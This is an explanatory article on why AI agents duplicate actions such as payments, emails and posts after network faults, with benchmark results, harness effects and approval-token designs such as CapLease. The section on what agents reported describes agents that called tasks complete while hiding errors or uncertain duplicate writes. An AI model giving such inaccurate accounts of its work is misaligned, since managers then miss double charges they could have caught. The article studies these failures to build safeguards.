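HTTP has a standard check for this kind of problem. A server can label each version of a record with an entity tag (ETag), a short string that changes when the content does. A client that has read the record sends the tag back in the If-Match header of its next request. If the record has changed in the meantime, the server must not carry out the request and normally returns 412 (Precondition Failed).

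Suppose Alder stores the company's bills with the bank details for each, and the manager approves invoice 1042 when its tag is "v3". Someone then edits the account number, which changes the tag to "v4". The harness sends the payment request with "v3" in the If-Match header, and Alder rejects it. The manager can then check the new account number before any money moves.

The header isn't enough by itself, because the sender chooses its value. After a 412, the agent could read the bill again and resend the request with "v4" and the old approval. The issuer therefore has to write "v3" into the approval token, and Alder has to compare it with the current tag. The comparison and the debit must happen in one atomic step, or the bill could be edited between them.

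If-Match can also catch some retries. When Alder pays the bill, it marks the bill as paid, which changes the tag, so a second request with "v3" fails the check. The HTTP standard lets the server report success anyway if the requested change appears to have already taken effect, since the first reply may have been lost. If Alder returns a 412 instead, that could mean either that the payment went through or that somebody edited the bill, so the harness has to read the bill to find out.

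Strict version checks can block payments over harmless changes. If a colleague adds a comment to the bill, its version tag changes and the manager has to approve it again. Alder could avoid this by computing a separate version tag from only the payee, the bank account, the amount and the invoice number.

If the invoice exists only in the accounting service, Alder has no current version to compare. The issuer can then put the supplier's bank account number into the token, so a later edit to the invoice won't redirect the money. But if the supplier really has changed banks, the payment will go to the old account.

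## How often do agents repeat an action after an error?

These defences matter more if agents often send a request twice. Experiments published between September and November 2026 suggest that how often they do so depends mainly on the type of fault. The best models rarely repeat a write when a quick read-back would show that the first one went through, but they repeat it more often than not when the first request is still on its way and a read-back can't yet show it.

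Most of the evidence comes from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, for which Jiapeng Li built a simulated environment called LIMBO. In September 2026, Li ran nine models through 25,930 episodes in total, each a single attempt by an agent at one task.

### Six services and a hidden ledger

LIMBO simulates a social media tool, a billing service, a ticket system, email, a database and a service that deploys software. Its twelve kinds of task resemble routine office work. In one, the agent bills two or three customers for an invoice and emails the finance team. The longest needs about ten writes across five services.

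In most episodes, LIMBO injects one fault into a write that Li chose in advance. The twelve fault modes include lost requests, lost replies, misleading HTTP 500 errors, late commits and batches that stop halfway. In another mode, redelivery, the network delivers a request twice although it was sent only once. The rest are plain refusals, such as a rate limit, where the agent can tell that nothing happened.

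The services differ in how much help they give an agent after a fault. In the standard version, only billing and one of the four social platforms accept idempotency keys. The agent can check the list of charges immediately, but a sent email takes up to two minutes to appear, and one social platform has no list of posts at all. The agent can also wait, on a simulated clock, or ask an on-call operator, who knows what happened and answers after 15 simulated minutes. The agent ends each task with a report that includes any operations whose outcome it is unsure of.

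LIMBO records every side effect in a ledger that the agent can't read, and grades the episode from that ledger and the final state of the services. A duplicate counts even if the agent later reverses it, because a customer who gets a refund for a double charge was still charged twice. The evaluator in the Venmo test didn't keep such a count, so it missed Alex's second $200.

### Why each fault has a twin

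An agent that never retries would get full marks on a test containing only lost replies, even though it would leave bills unpaid whenever the network lost the request itself. If the test contained only lost requests, an agent could score well by retrying without checking whether the first request went through.

LIMBO therefore runs the same task with both faults. In both versions, the agent gets a byte-identical timeout message, the clock moves forward by the same amount, and only the ledger differs. To do well in both, an agent has to find out what happened, ask someone who knows, or send a request that is safe to repeat.

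This is fair only if nothing reveals the answer to the agents, so Li compared their first action after the timeout in 136 such pairs. The action was the same in 87% of pairs, compared with 82% for two separate runs of an identical episode, so the agents evidently couldn't tell the two versions apart.

### Results by fault

Li counts six of the nine models as frontier models: three from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, Google and xAI. Microsoft's MAI-Code 1.1 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini form a weaker group. The table shows how often each group duplicated the write.

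| What happened to the write | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| It took effect, but the service returned HTTP 500 | 8% | 47% |
| It took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 75% |

The ninth model, GPT-4.1, is much older and completed only 87% of its episodes, so Li leaves it out of the pooled figures. It duplicated 83% of the writes in the cases that a read-back could have settled.

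When the request had never executed, agents completed the task in 99% of episodes and caused a duplicate in only 0.6%, so the frontier models' low duplication rates are not due to a reluctance to retry. Across lost replies, misleading 500 errors and half-finished batches, Gemini 3.8 Flash duplicated 14% of writes and Grok 4.7 duplicated 11%, while the other four frontier models duplicated 0% or 1%.

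Checking whether a request took effect before repeating it protects these models from duplicating actions in other cases, but it can fail when the request commits late. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn, and the request timed out. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement and posted it again. It then checked the list once more, finished the remaining steps and reported the task as completed. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the first request, so the company had announced the release twice. GPT-6 Astra, given the same task and fault, asked the operator and ended up with one post.

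The agents' waits didn't prevent duplicates either. In 123 episodes with a late commit, the agent waited at least a minute before resending the write, and all 123 produced a duplicate. Nearly all involved a service whose records lag. Suppose an email request is sent at 09:00:00 and times out at 09:00:30. According to the documentation, sent mail can take two minutes to appear in search results, so the agent checks at 09:02:30. But the email leaves only at 09:01:30 and appears at 09:03:30. The agent checked a minute too early because it counted the lag from the timeout instead of from when the email left.

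Agents that never sent the write again had a duplicate in only 1% of 84 episodes. This is probably why GPT-6 Astra did best on late commits, with duplicates in 25% of episodes, versus 46% to 72% for the other frontier models.

After a redelivery, the agent gets a normal success message, so it has no reason to check, and only a key that it sent in advance can prevent the second execution. The rate was 74% or 75% for all eight models in the table, and it seems to depend more on LIMBO's mix of services than on the models. It would be lower in an environment where more services accepted keys, and close to zero where all of them did.

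### A read-back can do more harm than good

In LIMBO, frontier models duplicated writes without a key more often when they could check whether a write had gone through, even though checking should reduce duplicates. After a fault, they duplicated 28% of these writes when the service's records were always up to date, 31% when the records lagged, and 13% when the service offered no way to check.

The agents' behaviour explains the difference. When they had no read-back, they asked the operator in 87% of episodes. The operator took 15 minutes to reply, and by then a request delayed by 90 seconds had already executed. Agents that had a read-back nearly always used it and relied on the result, even though it couldn't show a request that was still in flight.

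This finding comes from one simulated platform with an operator who is always right, so it's weak evidence for removing the list of payments from a real service. After an ordinary lost reply, checking the records before acting worked very well if they were up to date. Agents that checked up-to-date records had duplicates in 0.8% of cases, compared with 13.4% for agents that checked records that lagged.

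A safety layer that Li calls the guard sits between the model and the tools and adds an idempotency key wherever the service accepts one. When the model repeats a write whose outcome is unknown, the guard first looks for the original, waiting out any documented lag. If it can't check the write, it blocks the repeat and tells the model to ask the operator. It also attaches a note to the error saying that the outcome is unknown and that the guard will check before any identical retry.

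For GPT-6 Sol, this note increased duplicates after late commits from 50% without the guard to 71% with it. In these episodes, the model asked the operator less often (3%, down from 12%) and checked and retried more often (88%, up from 59%), but the guard's check was no better than the model's at finding a request in flight. Li concludes that such a layer should add keys silently, or state that the outcome is uncertain without offering to resolve it.

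The guard did help the weakest model in that experiment. MAI-Code's exactly-once success rate, the share of runs that finished the task with each required side effect happening once, rose from 59% to 76%. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 77%. A simpler wrapper that only checks before a retry made almost no difference overall. Li modelled it on the one in Mansoor, Phadke and Rana's *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026).

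No client-side layer could have done much better. Li also tested a hypothetical one that has complete information about requests in flight and suppresses retries whenever the original write will execute, and it reached 87%. Nearly all of its remaining duplicates came from redelivery to services without idempotency keys, which client-side software can't prevent.

### What changed when every write accepted a key

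Li then added an optional idempotency key to every non-idempotent write in LIMBO, described it in the tool's documentation and changed nothing else. Four models, including the weaker MAI-Code, repeated the episodes. Without being told to, they attached a key in 98% of the episodes with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

| Fault | Keys on few writes | Keys on every write |
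|---|---|---|
| Reply lost | 9% | 4% |
| Misleading HTTP 500 | 21% | 6% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% |
| Batch stopped halfway | 25% | 0% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% |

With the guard adding any missing keys as well, exactly-once success reached 99%.

The remaining duplicates came from late commits in which the agent did not reuse an original key. In 432 cases, the agent resent the write with its original key, and none led to a duplicate. In 56 others, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those led to a duplicate. In two cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both led to a duplicate.

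In both situations, the model set the key separately for each call. Li suggests that the harness instead keep one key for each intended action, as in the last row of the earlier 27-request calculation, and substitute it for any key the model supplies on a retry.

### The price of waiting

Under Li's first proposition, a sender without idempotency keys can wait out the original request if that request's delay has a known limit. To measure the overhead, Li had the harness delay each retry until a set time plus the documented lag had passed since the original request, and then look for the original.

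The late request always executed after 90 seconds in one set of episodes, while in the other the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours. The table gives the share of episodes with exactly-once success and the average episode length in simulated minutes.

| Policy | Delay of 90 seconds | Delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39%, 2.9 min | 34%, 2.8 min |
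| Wait 1 minute | 43%, 3.2 min | 42%, 2.9 min |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99%, 3.8 min | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99%, 6.2 min | 67%, 6.1 min |
| Wait 15 minutes | Not tested | 71%, 14.3 min |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84%, 49.9 min |
| Keys on every write, plus the guard | 93%, 1.5 min | 94%, 1.5 min |

Waiting works very well when the delay is short and the harness operator knows the longest it can last. Waiting two minutes was enough in 99% of cases, a better result than with idempotency keys, which agents sometimes misused. Waiting one minute hardly helped, because the request was still in progress when the wait ended.

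When delays vary, each extra minute raises the success rate by less. Increasing the time from five minutes to an hour made the average episode eight times as long and raised success from 67% to 84%. An hour still covered the delay in only 82% of the simulated cases. The exact percentages depend on the spread of delays, which Li chose.

### Does the harness matter?

Li ran the same tests in a bare tool-calling loop and in three harnesses that people use for real work: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI. The overall duplicate rates were between 26% and 30% in all four. When every write accepted a key, GPT-5.6 Sol produced no duplicates in any of them. Token use varied much more. An average Codex episode used about 153,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), compared with about 12,000 in the bare loop.

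A harness can still do damage. In another condition, Li added a layer that silently repeated any call that ended in a timeout, a server error or a rate limit, up to three times, as many client libraries do by default. Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%, and the careful models lost their advantage. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 77% to 51% because the layer had already resent the write before any error reached the model.

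In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found the same with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. They dropped the reply after the write had taken effect, and their harness reissued a failed call up to three times. The harness caused duplicates in 53% of trials. On five workflows where neither a key nor a database rule blocked the repeat, all 400 trials produced a duplicate. Attaching keys to every write lowered the overall rate only to 45%, because just three of the twelve workflows used a service that honoured them. Those three produced no duplicates.

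Li statistically divided the explained variation in duplicates among several factors. When a read-back could show whether the action had gone through, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variation, and the service's features, such as keys and up-to-date records, accounted for 30%. For late commits and redelivery, the model's share was 8% and the service's was 81%. If a company's payment service accepts no keys, switching to a better model would therefore do little to reduce duplicates from those two faults.

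### One sentence in the instructions

Every task in LIMBO ends with a sentence asking the agent to make each action happen exactly once. Few managers would include that sentence when approving an invoice. When Li removed it for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a read-back can settle and from 58% to 71% on late commits, but hardly changed on redelivery. On faults that a read-back can settle, duplicates rose from 29% to 51% for the weaker models and from 4% to 7% for the frontier models. The main LIMBO figures therefore somewhat understate how often agents repeat actions when working from ordinary instructions.

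Removing the statements about lagging records from the tool descriptions raised the duplicate rate from 22% to 34%. Adding an explicit warning that a write is not idempotent didn't help; the duplicate rate was 24%. Five sentences of general advice on retries raised MAI-Code's exactly-once success rate from 59% to 67% but didn't improve the results of the strongest models, which seem to have learned it already.

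After an ambiguous fault, the agents repeated an irreversible write, such as sending an email, without checking in 9.6% of episodes, and a reversible one in 6.3%. The difference is too uncertain to show that they were less careful with irreversible writes, but there is no sign that they were more careful.

Shengyao Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026) also found that giving agents a status query or a stable key makes a large difference. In 81 software engineering scenarios, Sun showed five models the same timeout whether or not the action had succeeded. According to Li's summary, the models retried blindly about half the time when they had neither a query nor a key. Li's frontier models did much better on lost replies, but the comparison is loose because Sun's study left out lagging records and half-finished batches, and Li's main figures come from tasks that included the sentence about acting exactly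 once.

### The label on a second key

A model may use the wrong idempotency key even if it understands how the keys work. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested this with a single decision after a timeout. The prompt described a task, such as creating a software release, and gave the original request's key, say key-A. It explained that the service merges requests with the same key, that a different key gives no protection, and that a search with no result proves nothing. The right answer was to retry with key-A.

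OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave that answer all 40 times. Liu and colleagues then added one line mentioning a second, invalid key, and changed only the words describing that key.

| Description of the second key | Retried with the right key | Retried with the wrong key | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |
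| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |

Three further wordings of each description gave similar results. Luna used the right key in 113 of 120 decisions with neutral descriptions and in 27 of 120 when the line mentioned a "recovery key". That label is suggestive, but the larger GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra used the right key 40 out of 40 times under every original description. Luna also answered with its reasoning turned off. Still, a second key could easily appear in an agent's conversation history. If the agent had looked up a colleague's payment for another bill, the tool's reply might include that payment's key next to the one for invoice 1042.

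The table also shows why counting duplicates is not enough. Luna never risked a duplicate under the second and third descriptions, but under the third it left 18 of 40 tasks unfinished. Liu and colleagues therefore score whether the evidence justified a retry separately from the outcome. They replay each decision in three versions of events: the original request failed for good, is still running, or succeeded but doesn't show up yet. A retry with the wrong key gives the right result in the first version and a duplicate in the other two. They count the retry as unjustified in all three because the model could not know which version it was in.

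A separate test without keys varied the order in which the prompt listed the possible actions. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first. The prompts gave too little information about the service for either choice to be clearly right, and most of the effect came from two of the four tasks. Still, the result suggests that a retry rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

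A single decision is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave over a whole task. In one of RetryBench's supporting tests, GPT-5.6 Sol left the outcome unresolved in all 128 decisions, which appears cautious. But in LIMBO, where it could make up to 40 tool calls, the same model duplicated 65% of late commits. The tasks and settings differ, but an agent that declines to retry at one step can still retry at a later one.

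### Agents that neither check nor retry

Weaker models often make the opposite mistake and assume that the action worked. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 open-weight models twelve tasks in which the first attempt to change a system returned an ambiguous status. Each task again had two versions, one in which the change had taken effect and one in which it hadn't.

The ambiguous status came up in 310 episodes. In 63 of them, the agent successfully checked the affected record before doing anything else to it. In 12, it retried first. In the other 235, it neither retried nor successfully checked the record, and in 214 of those it went on to submit its work as usual.

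When the change had taken effect, the models reached the goal in 67 of 180 episodes, about as often as when the status was clear (70 of 180). When the change had not taken effect, they reached the goal in only 14 of 180. Counting duplicates would not reveal this problem. If such an agent handled invoice 1042, it would be more likely to leave the supplier unpaid than to pay twice.

Zhu and colleagues ran this breakdown after seeing the results, and they counted some agents whose attempts the system rejected as having done neither. Many of the models were small, and three couldn't complete any of the 24 tasks even without a fault. The frontier models in LIMBO did not show this tendency.

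*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* shows a similar pattern for model strength. Its 16 models faced several kinds of problem, including text planted by strangers and instructions from people with no authority over the task. Failed writes with an unknown outcome did the most damage to the weaker models' results, causing them to fail 34% of the tasks they had otherwise passed. For stronger models, the unauthorised instructions caused the largest drop.

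### What the agents reported

The manager who approved the payment will usually read only the agent's final message. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 episodes that produced at least one duplicate. In 80%, it also listed no operation as uncertain, so a manager reading the report would have had no reason to look for a second payment.

Many of these reports were honest mistakes. The agent has seen only success messages after a redelivery, and a duplicate from a late commit may not appear until the agent has finished its checks. But an agent that has retried after a timeout knows that the first attempt's outcome was uncertain, and it could say so. In one episode, GPT-5.4 mini got an HTTP 500 when it sent an email, immediately sent the email again and reported the task as completed. If it had mentioned the error, someone could have checked the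 sent mail.

The harness could add that sentence itself. It logs every request that timed out, so it can list them next to the agent's summary without relying on the model to include them.

### From test results to duplicates per day

Every rate in this section applies only to cases where the experimenters planted a fault. How often agents repeat actions in real services depends heavily on how often such faults occur there, which none of the studies measures.

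In the earlier example, a company's agents make 100,000 writes a day, and 100 of them take effect even though the request timed out. If 95 of those are lost replies and five are late commits, the frontier models' duplicate rates in LIMBO (0.5% for lost replies and 56% for late commits) give about 3.3 duplicates a day. Blind retries would produce 100. If half of the 100 are late commits, the same rates give about 28. The difference comes from the share of late commits, which the company probably doesn't know. Redelivery would add duplicates in either case, at an equally uncertain rate.

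The risk of duplicating the invoice is lower than those totals suggest if the payment service accepts idempotency keys, as LIMBO's billing service does. Frontier models duplicated only 1.5% of the writes that accepted a key, across all faults that hid a successful write except redelivery. Most of the duplicates in LIMBO were posts, tickets, emails and deployments.

These figures are less certain than their precision suggests. LIMBO has only twelve kinds of task, and the 56% for late commits comes from individual models with wide ranges; the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra, for example, runs from 13% to 42%. Li registered the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, which guards against picking favourable results afterwards. But Li added several of the most striking experiments later and labels them exploratory, including those on keys for every write, on waiting and on the missing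 sentence. The drop from 28% to 4% is very likely to appear elsewhere, because it is so large and follows directly from how keys work. The smaller differences between models are less certain.

LIMBO's agents also didn't need approval for writes. An agent that does need approval could also respond to a timeout by asking the manager to approve the payment again, and these experiments can't show how often that would happen.

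## Is a single-use approval enough if the agent can obtain a new one?

An agent that needs approval for a payment may request another approval token after a timeout. If the issuer creates one without asking the manager again, the agent can pay the supplier twice, for a total of $960, even though the payment service accepts each token only once.

### One click, two tokens

Suppose the manager clicks "approve" once for the $480 payment of invoice 1042, and the issuer keeps that approval on file for the rest of the day:

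1. The issuer creates a token with the jti "A1", and the agent attaches it to the payment request.
2. The payment service records A1 as used and pays the supplier, but the network loses the reply.
3. The agent asks the issuer for permission to pay invoice 1042.
4. The issuer finds the manager's approval on file and creates a second token, with the jti "B2".
5. The payment service has no record of B2, so it pays the supplier again.

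Every check worked as intended. Both tokens had valid signatures and named the right service, payee, amount and invoice, and the agent used each once. The record of used tokens doesn't link them because the issuer gives every token a new jti. If the service also uses the jti as its idempotency key, the second token has a new key too.

In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this failure semantic replay, in which newly issued tokens let one approval produce more side effects than it allowed. It can happen without an attacker or a faulty model. Two workers on the same task may each request a token for the payment, or an agent may delegate the payment to a second agent that requests its own.

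Spending limits fail in a similar way if nobody adds up the payments. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested the sample software for AP2, Google's payment protocol. The software applies a mandate's total budget only if the company using it stores past payments and passes them to the check. Otherwise, each payment is checked on its own, so a $500 budget would allow two payments of $480.

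### SUDP and its single-use grants

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, propose a strict form of single use. The main purpose of their protocol is to keep passwords and keys away from the agent, so a separate program called the custodian holds the company's login for the payment service. A payment works like this:

1. The agent proposes to pay $480 for invoice 1042. The custodian creates a random value, r, which is valid for a few minutes.
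2. The manager's device displays the payment. If the manager agrees, the device signs a hash that combines r with a hash of the payment's details. The signed result is called a grant.
3. The custodian deletes r from its list of valid values, then checks the expiry time and the signature.
4. If the checks succeed, the custodian makes the payment itself and returns the result to the agent.

An agent that presents the same grant again gets a refusal because r is no longer on the list. Changing the payee or the amount invalidates the signature. The manager can also sign a grant for several uses, or for unlimited use until it expires.

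However, these steps don't link a new grant to an earlier one for the same invoice. If the agent proposes the payment again after a lost reply, the custodian creates a new r, and a new signature on it makes a second valid grant.

Whether this is semantic replay depends on who signs. If the manager has to sign every grant, a second grant requires a second decision, even if the manager makes it by mistake. But Yu and colleagues also allow another agent to sign, and they don't specify its approval policy. If that agent treats the manager's earlier click as still valid, it would sign the second grant automatically, and the supplier would receive two payments from one click.

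### How CapLease keeps count

Xu and colleagues propose a system called CapLease, which counts the uses of a decision instead of the uses of a token. It starts work after some other check has established that the action is allowed. It identifies an approval by three things:

- **The action's identity**, written σ, combines the user, the operation, its complete arguments and the resource it affects. For invoice 1042, these would be the manager, "pay a supplier", the payment details and the company's account.
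- **The confirmation event**, e, is the manager's click. It is tied to the displayed action, the person and the budget.
- **The budget**, b, is the number of times the action may happen, here one.

The issuer also records which program may act, in which session and for which task. These details restrict the use of the approval but are not part of its identity, so the agent can't obtain a second payment by starting a new session or passing the task to another agent.

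For invoice 1042, the process would run as follows:

1. The issuer works out σ from the full request and checks that the manager's click covers it.
2. In one transaction, the issuer looks for a record with this σ and this e. If there is none, it creates one with its own number, ν, and one slot in the state Issued. The database allows only one record for each pair, so a later request gets the existing record.
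3. The issuer returns a manifest, which is an authenticated copy of the record.
4. The program that will make the payment checks the manifest and changes the slot from Issued to Prepared in one atomic step. If several workers try this at once, only one succeeds.
5. The same step creates the idempotency key k = H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool), a hash of the record number, the slot number j and the name of the tool. The program sends the payment request with this key.
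6. The payment service returns a receipt containing the key. The ledger, the database that holds the records, checks it and changes the slot to Committed.

If the reply is lost, the slot stays at Prepared. When the agent asks for permission again, the issuer finds the same record, and the program resends the payment with the same key. The payment service returns the result of the first request, so the total stays at $480.

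The model can't omit or change the key, as some agents did in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, because the key comes from the record. A harness that has lost its own notes can recalculate the key as long as the ledger still has the record.

The manager can withdraw the approval only while the slot is at Issued. Once it is at Prepared, the payment may already be under way. If the agent delegates the payment, the second agent gets a share of the existing budget. With a budget of one, the first agent then can't make the payment itself.

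### Three limits and their conditions

CapLease limits the number of slots the issuer creates, the number it admits for execution and the number of effects in the outside world. Xu and colleagues write this as:

N(effects) ≤ N(admitted) ≤ N(issued) ≤ b

The unique record limits the slots to b. Each slot can move from Issued to Prepared only once, so the system can't admit more slots than it issued. Every retry for a slot carries the same key, so each admitted slot has at most one effect, provided the service honours the key.

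The first two limits need a ledger that processes competing changes in a single order and never loses or reverses a saved change. Programs must not be able to impersonate each other or forge manifests, and the system must recognise the same action when it is worded differently. The manager's click also needs an identifier that stays the same if the browser resends it. If the approval page created a new one each time, the issuer would record two decisions and allow two payments.

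*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes two ways harnesses match a person's answer to an approval request. One applies the answer to whichever request is current, which may be one the person never saw. The other gives each request an identifier and rejects an answer if the identifier is unknown or already has an answer. That identifier could be the basis for CapLease's confirmation event.

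The limit on effects also depends on the payment service honouring the idempotency key. Suppose the service ignores the key, and the program crashes after the payment but before saving the receipt. When the program restarts, it finds the slot at Prepared and sends the request again. The supplier receives two payments totalling $960, while the ledger correctly shows one issued slot and one admission.

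All three limits are maximums, so they don't guarantee that the supplier gets paid. A slot can remain at Prepared without anyone knowing whether the payment went through. Song Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured this problem in a separate system that builds its keys from a stable action identifier and the request's content. In 200 crash and replay tests, the full system never repeated an action, while each of three simpler versions repeated one 117 times. Song Xu then turned off the step that checks the target system after a crash to find out what happened. There were still no duplicates, but the outcome remained unknown in all 100 tests where the crash came after the action took effect. A company that uses CapLease therefore also needs something like Leach's completer to resend requests for slots stuck at Prepared, using their original keys.

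### How often agents asked again

Xu and colleagues measured how often agents repeat a request. They gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions, each with four kinds of uncertain outcome, and ran every combination three times. In 4,036 of the 10,152 runs (39.8%), the agent proposed an equivalent action again.

| What the agent encountered | Proposed the action again |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
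| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

The rates for the three model families ranged from 36% to 44%, so the behaviour isn't peculiar to one developer's models.

The issuer or the payment service may still stop a repeated proposal before it becomes a duplicate payment. This partly explains the gap between the 58% here and the 0.5% of writes that frontier models duplicated after a lost reply in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*. That study counted completed side effects, and its agents usually checked the service's records before acting. The models and tasks also differed. The 58% figure shows that issuers should expect repeated requests, but it can't be used to estimate how many invoices a company would pay twice.

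In the same test, an issuer that tracked only token identifiers always refused the old token and always created a new one. This result was certain in advance because Xu and colleagues defined that issuer to check nothing else. It shows what follows from the rule but not how many real issuers use it. An issuer that asked the manager before creating each token would behave differently.

### Tests of the controls

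A second experiment used 282 matched workflows, each with several planted problems. The table gives the share of workflows in which each control let a problem through. The "authority check" checks whether the action is allowed at all.

| Control | Unauthorised first action | Changed arguments | New token for a used approval | Same token twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority check only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
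| Record of uses only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Authority check and CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows show why a company needs both kinds of control. A record of uses doesn't show whether the manager should have approved the payment, and an authority check will approve the same valid payment again. Three published authority systems, Progent, PACT and AIRGuard, allowed between 1% and 11% of the unauthorised first actions, but all three allowed every repeat.

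SUDP's 100% result comes from a test in which it issued a second grant under the same confirmation event. That matches a deployment where a program signs automatically, but not one where the manager signs each grant. The result therefore doesn't show that one click on the manager's device could pay the supplier twice.

Xu and colleagues also ran 12,000 schedules in which they killed and restarted processes at twelve points. CapLease never admitted more actions than the budget allowed or made a used approval valid again. There were no duplicate effects when the receiving service honoured the key. In a control with a service that ignored the key, duplicates appeared when the action took effect before the receipt was saved. This confirms that the ledger alone can't guarantee a single payment.

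A system could score well on such tests by refusing everything, so the experimenters also checked 1,128 legitimate requests with budgets of one, two, five and ten. The full budget was usable in every case. The steps from issuing to committing took 0.92 milliseconds on average, which is negligible next to a 30-second timeout.

A refusal can still leave the agent stuck. In 100 tasks that included an attack, agents safely completed nine after a plain refusal, 37 when the refusal included a structured explanation, and 55 when the reason also guided a new plan. For invoice 1042, "this approval has already been used, and here is the payment" would be more useful than "access denied", which might prompt the agent to ask the manager again.

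### An ordinary database does equally well

Xu and colleagues built a second version, called Server Ledger, in which the program making the payment receives only an authenticated reference to the record instead of a manifest, and has the server check each step. The record, the three states and the idempotency key are the same as in CapLease.

Server Ledger matched CapLease in the workflow tests and also had no failures in ten other kinds of test, including delegation, simultaneous use and replayed confirmations. The tie is unsurprising because both versions used the same database transactions and receiving service. But it shows that the protection comes from the shared record and its atomic changes, and that putting more information into the token adds no protection.

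The manifest lets a separate program read an approval's scope directly, which may help when different teams run the issuer and the payment software. That program still has to contact the ledger before it pays, because a copy of the record can't show whether another worker has already used the slot. A company that runs both the issuer and the payment software could use a database table with a unique index on the action and the confirmation.

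British banks already record whether a customer's approval has been used. Under the country's open banking rules, a customer can approve a payment that an outside app then starts. According to Santander's payment interface documentation, the customer's consent has the status "Authorised" after approval and "Consumed" once the app has created a payment from it. Open Banking, which publishes the standard, has a status code for a consent "consumed successfully". The status belongs to the consent, so a new access token should not make the consent usable again.

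### Two genuine payments of $480

The record works only if the system can tell a repeat from a new action. Invoice numbers make this fairly easy, because they distinguish a payment for invoice 1042 from one for invoice 1057. But suppose the company owes the same supplier two $480 deposits for separate orders, and neither has an invoice number. The second deposit has the same payee, amount and account as the first, so it looks like a retry.

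Some designs use content and time to decide whether a request is a repeat. The wrapper in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* hashes the agent's identifier, the type of action, the content and a time bucket to create its key. With ten-minute buckets, identical deposits requested by the same agent at 09:02 and 09:06 would get the same key, and a service that honours it would pay only one.

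The same rule can also turn one payment into two. If the agent calls the payment tool at 09:09:50 and calls it again after a timeout at 09:10:20, the second call falls into a new ten-minute bucket and gets a new key. With a 30-second gap, this would happen to about one repeated call in twenty. Longer buckets would duplicate fewer payments but merge more that were meant to be separate.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes its key from chosen input fields and by default returns the first request's stored result for 24 hours. If those fields were only the payee and the amount, it would treat the two deposits as one request even if they were hours apart.

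Client-chosen keys, which Featonby prefers to content hashes, don't always prevent duplicate deposits either, because an agent that wrongly believes the first deposit failed would choose a new key.

The manager knows how many deposits the company owes, so whether a second, identical deposit is allowed has to depend on the manager's decisions. In CapLease, a second click creates a new confirmation event, which leads to a new record and a new key even though the action is identical. The manager could also approve both deposits at once with a budget of two.

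| What the manager approves | What the agent does | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| One deposit | Pays it and retries after a lost reply | $480 |
| One deposit | Pays it and requests another token | $480 |
| Two deposits, with separate clicks | Pays both | $960 |
| Two deposits, with a budget of two | Pays both and retries one | $960 |

These totals assume that the payment service honours the keys.

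A fresh confirmation helps only if the manager understands the question. Suppose the first deposit times out and the agent, instead of retrying, asks the manager to approve a $480 deposit. The manager assumes the first attempt failed and approves again. CapLease treats this as a second decision and allows a second payment. The approval page could prevent the mistake by searching the ledger for the same action, warning that an earlier payment may have gone through, and letting the manager choose whether to finish that payment or make another.

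The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built merges identical requests while one is waiting for an answer, so a burst of retries produces only one question. But if the agent requested both deposits at the same time, the manager would see one question for two real debts. The gateway's formal proof of single use applies to each approval identifier separately, so it doesn't cover a person who approves the same payment twice by mistake.

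### When the wording changes

Even with a stable confirmation, software has to recognise the same action when it is written differently. "$480" and "480.00 USD" are the same amount, but a different account number makes a different payment. CapLease puts requests into a standard form before hashing them, using rules written for each tool.

Xu and colleagues tested these rules on 324 pairs of equivalent requests and 324 pairs with different effects, across 27 high-risk tools. The rules cut the share of equivalent pairs that the system failed to match from 13.9% (about 45 pairs) to 0.9% (three pairs). They never merged two requests with different effects, but with only 324 such pairs tested, the true error rate could still be almost 1%.

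Failing to match a reworded request to the original does the most harm when a policy approves payments automatically, because the policy may approve the reworded request as a new action. When a manager approves each payment, CapLease should refuse to apply the earlier approval to the reworded request, so the agent would have to ask the manager again. But a search of the ledger for the same action would find no match, so the manager would get no warning about the earlier request.

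If the software wrongly treats two separate payment requests as one, a genuine bill goes unpaid, and a success message may hide the problem. The supplier may charge a late fee or stop deliveries. If the system openly refuses the second payment, somebody can still approve it, whereas money paid twice has to be recovered. So it seems better to stop and ask when the software can't tell whether two payment requests are the same. CapLease likewise rejects a request whose identity is ambiguous.

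## What is repeated when an agent's run is resumed or restored?

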